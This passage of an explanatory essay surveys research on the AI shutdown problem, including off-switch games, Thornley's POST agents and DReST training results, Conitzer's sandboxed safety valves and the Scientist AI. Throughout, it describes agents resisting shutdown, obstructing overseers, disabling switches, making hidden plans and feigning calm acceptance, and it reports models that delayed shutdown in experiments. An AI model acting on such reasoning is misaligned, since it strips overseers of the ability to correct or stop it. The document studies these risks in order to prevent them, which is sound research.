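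Real managers make mistakes. Suppose this one blocks a good rota, or approves a bad one, with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is above 0 as long as e is below about 0.43, so even a poor judge is useful to an agent this unsure. If the agent is 95% sure that the rota is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is better only if e is below about 0.095. The agent then has less use for the manager's judgement, even if the manager is just as reliable as before.

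| Agent's confidence that the rota is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent can stop needing people for upkeep by building power stations and repair robots, but it can stop needing their judgement just by learning, which its developers want it to do.

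An agent should sometimes stop deferring to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't keep an agent deferential just by making it permanently unsure of its goals, because an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

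A person can also judge perfectly but have no way to communicate that judgement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone build one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next, while the other shape could take a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it treats a block at the side as only weak evidence for the right shape. If it starts 30% confident in that shape, its confidence rises to just 46%, and the person has no move that would stop it from finishing the wrong one.

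Their remedy is for the robot to treat the person's move as a deliberate signal, since someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top. They prove that this works in a limited class of games, where the person's possible goals lead to actions the robot can tell apart.

### Neth's case against a guarantee

Neth illustrates the point about fallible people with a hotel booking, adapted from an example of Russell's. An assistant thinks that an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, the assistant does better to book without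 asking.

Letting the assistant hear her answer first doesn't help, because it would book the hotel even if she said no. With a 2% error rate, a "no" leaves about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, but she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't.

One reply is that an agent is right to overrule an unreliable person. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the agent's initial beliefs are sensible. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but now they have to give the agent the right initial beliefs about people's preferences, which is presumably just as hard. I think this is Neth's most damaging point.

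Another reply is that agents would still defer nearly all the time. Neth objects that one failure could be irreversible, and that misleading answers are too common to dismiss. Higher stakes give an agent more reason to ask. In the rota example, if a bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, an agent with 99.9% confidence would defer to a manager with an error rate of up to about 9%, instead of 0.2%. But this helps only if the agent recognises how bad the outcome could be.

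Neth also questions whether agents will always want information. The proof assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact revision is also too demanding for realistic computers, so a sensible agent would doubt its ability to do it. These objections mean that agents aren't guaranteed to ask, but they don't show that ordinary agents would often refuse.

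### Should robots be obedient?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. If its model of people is right, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

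The result can reverse if the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of those things disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. For example, a scheduler that accounts for pay and hours but not school holidays might dismiss a manager's objection to an August rota as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant things were more obedient, and still did better than blindly obedient ones.

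Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first orders, for example the first ten, while testing whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

### An agent that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

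The formula 6 − 14e applies to any judge, including the agent. If the manager errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.6. If the agent could read years of staff messages and then judge with a 2% error rate, deciding for itself would be worth 5.72, so it would do better to keep the manager away from the switch. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it reads the messages.

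The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI would have good reason to ask people about colours, but no answer would make it reconsider making paperclips.

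Defenders can correctly reply that an agent that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting, and that no rational learner would defer forever. But this assumes that the right answer was among the possibilities the agent considered. Otherwise, more evidence only makes the agent surer of a wrong answer. Once it was sure, it would also have the incentive Clark describes to weaken oversight.

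A better reply is that people may know facts the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could choose a plan that the person knows to be disastrous. For instance, the manager might have heard that the warehouse is about to close. An agent can therefore have reason to listen even when it is certain about preferences, though this reason too weakens as the agent becomes better informed. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the agent knows everything the person has observed, so it doesn't cover this case.

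*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could defeat the scheme. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In a tenth of cases, the robot's formula has a plus sign where the minus should be. If θ is 1, the risky option is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at +54. The robot can infer from an order to shut down that θ is 1, but the wrong sign then makes it value the risky option more highly.

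If the robot also had a hard-coded rule to stop on command, the person could limit the damage. But a robot that knew about the rule might avoid situations in which anyone could give the command. Carey still thinks shutdown is safer when it relies on one small, carefully checked component than when it relies on a complete model of human values. Elliott Thornley also proposes a way to make shutdown work whether or not the agent has learned the right goal.

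Uncertainty therefore protects people best while the agent still knows it has much to learn. If the agent later becomes confident of something false, uncertainty protects them least, even though they would then need the off switch most.

### Training language models to ask

I know of no developer that trains a current commercial language model by solving an assistance game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe how someone might do this, but as future work. They argue that ordinary training on human feedback discourages uncertainty, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly, and people may rate a clarifying question lower than a confident answer. It can also reward deception, since raters can be fooled.

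Laidlaw and colleagues developed an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person can see the plan, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person does, choosing among more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it reward. They got better results by training the assistant to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and then to search for helpful actions.

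With a simulated builder, this assistant placed about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When someone broke a wrongly placed block, the assistant often removed similar ones. Russell hopes correction will work in much this way, though this assistant had no off switch to protect or disable.

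The details of the reward matter a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with the standard method but rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

The closest related training for language models teaches them to ask questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from image descriptions and rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the training improved its questions, not its guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model also produced images closer to what they wanted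 and asked fewer questions.

Deciding when to ask is harder. When M R and colleagues let their trained models choose when to stop asking, the models usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports that an untrained model asked no question in 73.9% of ambiguous cases but asked one in 51.9% of cases that needed none. Training largely fixed both faults. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to teach small models to ask informative questions, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) finds that this behaviour is still rare in practice.

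*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the person. The method avoids inferring the person's goals, and the assistant can defer without having to be unsure what the person wants.

Asking good questions is only part of what Russell proposes. A model could learn to ask what colour a car should be and still carry on after a request to stop, just as the AI in Astral Codex Ten's example could ask about colours and go on making paperclips. Running ShutdownMod on a model before and after this kind of training would show whether learning to ask also makes it more likely to stop.

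## Agents with no preference for continuing to run

An agent that learns its goal from people may stop deferring to them once it is confident about that goal, even if the goal is wrong. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has developed a way to make agents accept shutdown whatever they have learned, by removing their preferences about when they stop. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown.

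### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as the task of building a corrigible agent. Thornley's version from 2024, which Thorstad quotes, asks for less. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

An agent that frightens people into pressing the shutdown button fails the second condition. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

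Developers could instead try to make agents unable to resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that this would be difficult and would sacrifice a lot, since agents are much more useful with web browsers, messaging and robot limbs. Thornley therefore focuses on agents' motives.

### Why most preferences lead to interference

Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose someone will press the scheduling agent's button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the chance of a press to 0.1 by obstructing that person, or raise it to 0.9 by trying to press the button itself. It obstructs the person if it prefers what it expects to happen while it runs over what it expects after shutdown, and tries to press the button if it has the opposite preference.

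In Thorstad's presentation, the theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the outcome it likes better.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind which is more likely.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
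- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

The last assumption matters most for what follows. It sets the cost c to zero in the earlier inequality, r(p − q) > c, so any gain is enough reason to resist.

An agent exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing would have no reason to touch the button, but a small change can end that indifference. If the agent were indifferent between stopping now and staffing ten more shifts, the prospect of an eleventh would give it a reason to resist stopping.

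### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. On a walk, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. These preferences don't conflict, because the second depends on the request.

A shutdown request could change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. It also means that resisting would be disobedient, and an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent to disobeying them, so the sixth assumption would fail.

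Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. An agent that avoids early shutdown by pleasing its user is behaving well, unless it does so through manipulation. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that is not perfectly obedient but "will not eat me".

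Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't predict resistance, and most models in ShutdownMod usually stopped when asked. But Thornley wants protection for when training has failed, and then a developer can't count on the agent to care about requests.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Exact indifference is fragile only if an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposes giving up completeness and designing agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown.

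Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent these ordinary choices.

A POST agent goes further, because no improvement, however large, makes it prefer a run of one length to a run of another. The scheduling agent would always choose ten well-staffed weeks over ten badly staffed ones, but it would choose at random between running for ten weeks and running for eleven, however good the eleventh was.

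Omohundro's argument that other people can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences seems to apply here, and it would give the agent a reason to make its preferences consistent. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley's reply requires only that it be possible.

### From random choice to accepting shutdown

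An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be of little use. Thornley replies that real choices are never between two certain lengths of operation. Resisting might give the agent a 99% chance of running longer and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths are possible either way. A competent agent wouldn't assign either length a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change that.

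An agent with no preference between running for a shorter or longer time won't give up anything it values to make either more likely. Thornley calls this principle Neutrality. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spun a wheel to choose your flavour and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel.

In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown takes effort that would have made one paperclip, but makes a longer life much more likely:

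| Choice | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the average number of paperclips each choice would produce, so it resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent always allows it, even though its goal is badly wrong.

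The argument holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some length of life and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power. One exception is that an agent might block its off switch by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it because that was the most convenient site. To guard against this, Thornley suggests having several ways of shutting the agent down.

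Another exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it was powerful. It might then expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting would look better if the agent runs for longer and worse if it runs for less time, and Neutrality wouldn't settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

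### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley and colleagues train this behaviour with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested it on simple agents moving around small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models.

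In one of their grids, shutdown comes after two steps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. If the agent first steps on a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent plays the same grid many times, and in run i it earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

for collecting a coin of value c. Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

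The fraction c/m puts the two lengths on an equal footing. The small coin earns 2/2 = 1 in a short life, and the large coin earns 4/4 = 1 in a long one. The power of λ then makes repetition less rewarding. With λ at 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long life every time so far faces these rewards:

| Run | Long life again | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
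| 32 | 0.20 | 5.12 |

The agent would earn more by alternating between lengths, but it can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Over 32 runs, this earns about 32.7 on average, compared with 15.9 for always choosing the long life. An agent with this reward also learns to take the best coin available at whichever length it has chosen.

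### Results in grids and language models

Cullen and colleagues score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which with two lengths runs from 0 (always the same) to 1 (an even split). Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids that the agents had not seen:

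| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were more useful by this measure, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids, so the randomness may have kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

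In June 2026 an updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about shorter and longer lives. They then gave the models a different kind of prompt, in which a model could make a longer life more likely by accepting a worse score at every length. Doing so raised the expected score overall, so an agent that simply maximises expected score would do it and a neutral agent would not.

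| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer life | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to postpone shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The second row matters most because the training included no choices of that kind. The drop supports Thornley's prediction that a lack of preference between lengths leads to Neutrality. But under the theory, a neutral agent never gives something up to change how long it is likely to run, and a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still do so in 20–30% of cases.

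Llama also seems to have learned a cruder rule. After training, it tended to avoid influencing its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

These were questions with labelled answers, and the models had no tools. Running ShutdownMod on the same models would show whether the training affects an agent in the middle of a job.

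### Thorstad's charge of a high safety tax

Thorstad argues that this kind of training makes agents much worse at their work. In the grid with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average. Both score a perfect 1 for usefulness, because the measure does not count what an agent would have collected by running longer. If the large coin were worth 1,000, the agent that presses the button half the time would collect 501 on average and still score 1.

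Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that a neutral agent in the real world would act like a maximiser that was certain it couldn't affect when it stopped, rather than choosing at random. Thornley argues that such an agent can still plan ahead.

Thornley derives a stronger version of Neutrality, which scores each option by adding up its results over the possible lengths of the agent's run. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 in the next step if it is still running. Taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2, because the user gets $1 whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, because the user gets $3 only if the agent keeps running, so the agent invests. Developers can also set how much each length counts, which determines how patient the agent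 is.

This answers the claim that neutral agents must be short-sighted, but not the rest of Thorstad's objection. He compares them to someone who reasons that not paying tax leaves them better off whether or not they go to jail, and so doesn't pay. The reasoning ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. One of Thornley's own examples has the same structure:

| Choice | User's gain if the agent stops early | User's gain if it stops later | Chance of stopping early | Average gain |
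|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Stealing brings in one more dollar at each length, so an agent that cares only about the user's balance steals, although its user would be far better off if it worked instead. Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts it as a drawback. Because the agent doesn't resist shutdown, people can stop it and retrain it to avoid theft, then correct later mistakes the same way.

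Thornley had also considered the general form of the objection before Thorstad made it. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he prefers being free to being in jail, but a neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. The agent may therefore not be irrational, but the user has still lost $97.

A neutral agent loses more usefulness the more often its work would benefit from keeping itself in service. Suppose the company's scheduling agent is set to stop at five o'clock, but the operations manager would gladly give it another hour. A neutral agent wouldn't ask for the hour if asking took even a moment it could spend on the rota. In an office the loss is small, because the manager can extend the time without being asked. It could be much larger for an agent that works unattended for months. Retraining also works only for mistakes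 that people survive and notice, and a reckless agent could do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

### Plans made in advance

Neutral agents could also cause trouble by "managing the news". Suppose an agent will soon learn whether its prospects are good or bad. It might build a robot now that will keep the agent running only if the news is good. A long life would then be more likely to be a good one, so the plan improves the expected result of a long life without worsening that of a short one. In Thornley's example, the robot raises the expected result of a long life from 2.5 to 3.3.

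Once the news had arrived, the same agent wouldn't give up resources to resist, so the danger comes only from arrangements it makes beforehand. Thornley expects these to take enough resources to deter the agent in most cases. The version that takes the fewest is also likely to be the easiest to notice, because hiding the robot would take more and the agent wouldn't give up resources to avoid an early shutdown.

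The same reasoning applies to an agent that builds other agents. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do this. But exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to create other kinds of agents secretly.

### Making shutdown the goal

A more drastic design gives the agent the goal of being switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, credits the idea to Martin and colleagues in 2016 and to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson in 2025. People offer such an agent access to its off switch in exchange for useful work. For example, a company might promise to switch off a scheduling agent once it has staffed the month's shifts. If the agent turns out to be powerful enough to reach the switch by itself, it shuts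 itself down and the company loses only the rota.

An agent that wants to be off might also want to make sure nobody ever turns it back on. Conitzer warns that, to do this, it could create other AI systems, spend months preparing or destroy far more than itself. The agent might also notice that people switch off dangerous machines, and behave dangerously to get itself switched off, which Thornley's second condition forbids.

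Conitzer tries to reduce these risks by making it easier for an agent to shut itself down harmlessly than to do harm. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a simple off switch sits just outside it. The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. The agent's first goal is to press the switch. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful.

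The inner sandbox should open as soon as the agent gains any worrying ability. For example, developers could set up a public web page that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or could talk a person into opening a page, would use that ability to switch itself off. Conitzer shows that nobody would ever create a dangerous system if four assumptions held:

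- For every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that lesser level before they build a dangerous one.
- That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The third conflicts with experiments in which several models put off a shutdown to finish their task. Conitzer also suggests that a system trained to complete every objective might do its second job before its first. The fourth requires a company to give up a product just as it becomes more capable. Conitzer worries that developers would strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

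A system that succeeds in switching itself off could also cause a disaster if people depend on it. A powerful system might run for years before finding a way to switch itself off, and by then hospitals and power grids might rely on it. Conitzer therefore recommends shutdown methods that a system either finds at once or never finds.

### Training for indifference to ending

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants systems that place no value on their own continuation. Take two situations, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running. Let U be the agent's utility and G its success at its goal. The agent is indifferent in Mao's sense if

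U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Giving an agent no preference for continuing to run removes a survival drive, but the agent still has an instrumental reason to stay on whenever it would do better than its successor. Mao accepts this but moves the hard part of the shutdown problem into a further constraint, which would stop the agent from reasoning about its own existence as a means to anything.

Mao trained a model on 500 synthetic texts in which a writer calmly accepts an ending. All five of Mao's measures of the model's language moved in the intended direction. Mao did not test whether the trained model would also resist shutdown less, and acknowledges that a model might learn to sound calm about its own end while keeping a hidden preference to continue. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions when their models endorsed a charter they no longer followed.

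### A system that does not act

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by not building an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would not act in pursuit of a goal. The argument from instrumental reasons then fails at its first premise, because no future event matters to the system and staying on serves no purpose.

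Conitzer points out that a system that only answers questions might still manipulate the people who read its answers, though it would have no reason to do so unless it had some aim. A more ordinary problem is that a user could repeatedly ask the system which step would best achieve a goal and use software to carry out each step. The system and the software together would be an agent, and the shutdown problem would return.

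### Robots that should still avoid traffic

An agent with no interest in its own condition would be expensive to own. The computer scientist Robert Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, points out that it would have avoidable collisions, overheat and never go for repairs. Even a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger. Fisher wants robots to protect themselves within limits, by weighing damage to their own minds against harm to people and society. But if permanent deletion counts as damage, a robot that gives it even a small weight has some reason to resist being deleted.

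Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown narrowly, as the arrival of a particular signal. A robot crushed by a car has not received the signal, so its life counts as the same length as an undamaged robot's, but much worse. Suppose a litter-collecting robot has four steps before a scheduled shutdown and can do one unit of work in each. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of doing all four units and a 50% chance of doing none, for an average of two. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it does three units, so it waits.

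Under the narrow definition, if the signal failed and an engineer reached for the power cable, the robot would have the same reason to avoid the engineer as to avoid the car. The developer would therefore need to define shutdown to cover every method of stopping the robot, including the crude ones people use in an emergency.

The other designs handle damage less neatly. A robot whose goal is simply to be off might let the car hit it, since that could turn it off. Conitzer considers a more specific goal, in which the agent has to shut itself down by pressing the switch. This would give it a reason to stay in working order until then. Mao's indifferent agent would have a reason to avoid the car, because it couldn't collect litter if it were wrecked, but the extra constraint on reasoning about its own existence might prevent it from drawing that conclusion. A Scientist AI has no body to protect,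 and people would have to look after its computers.
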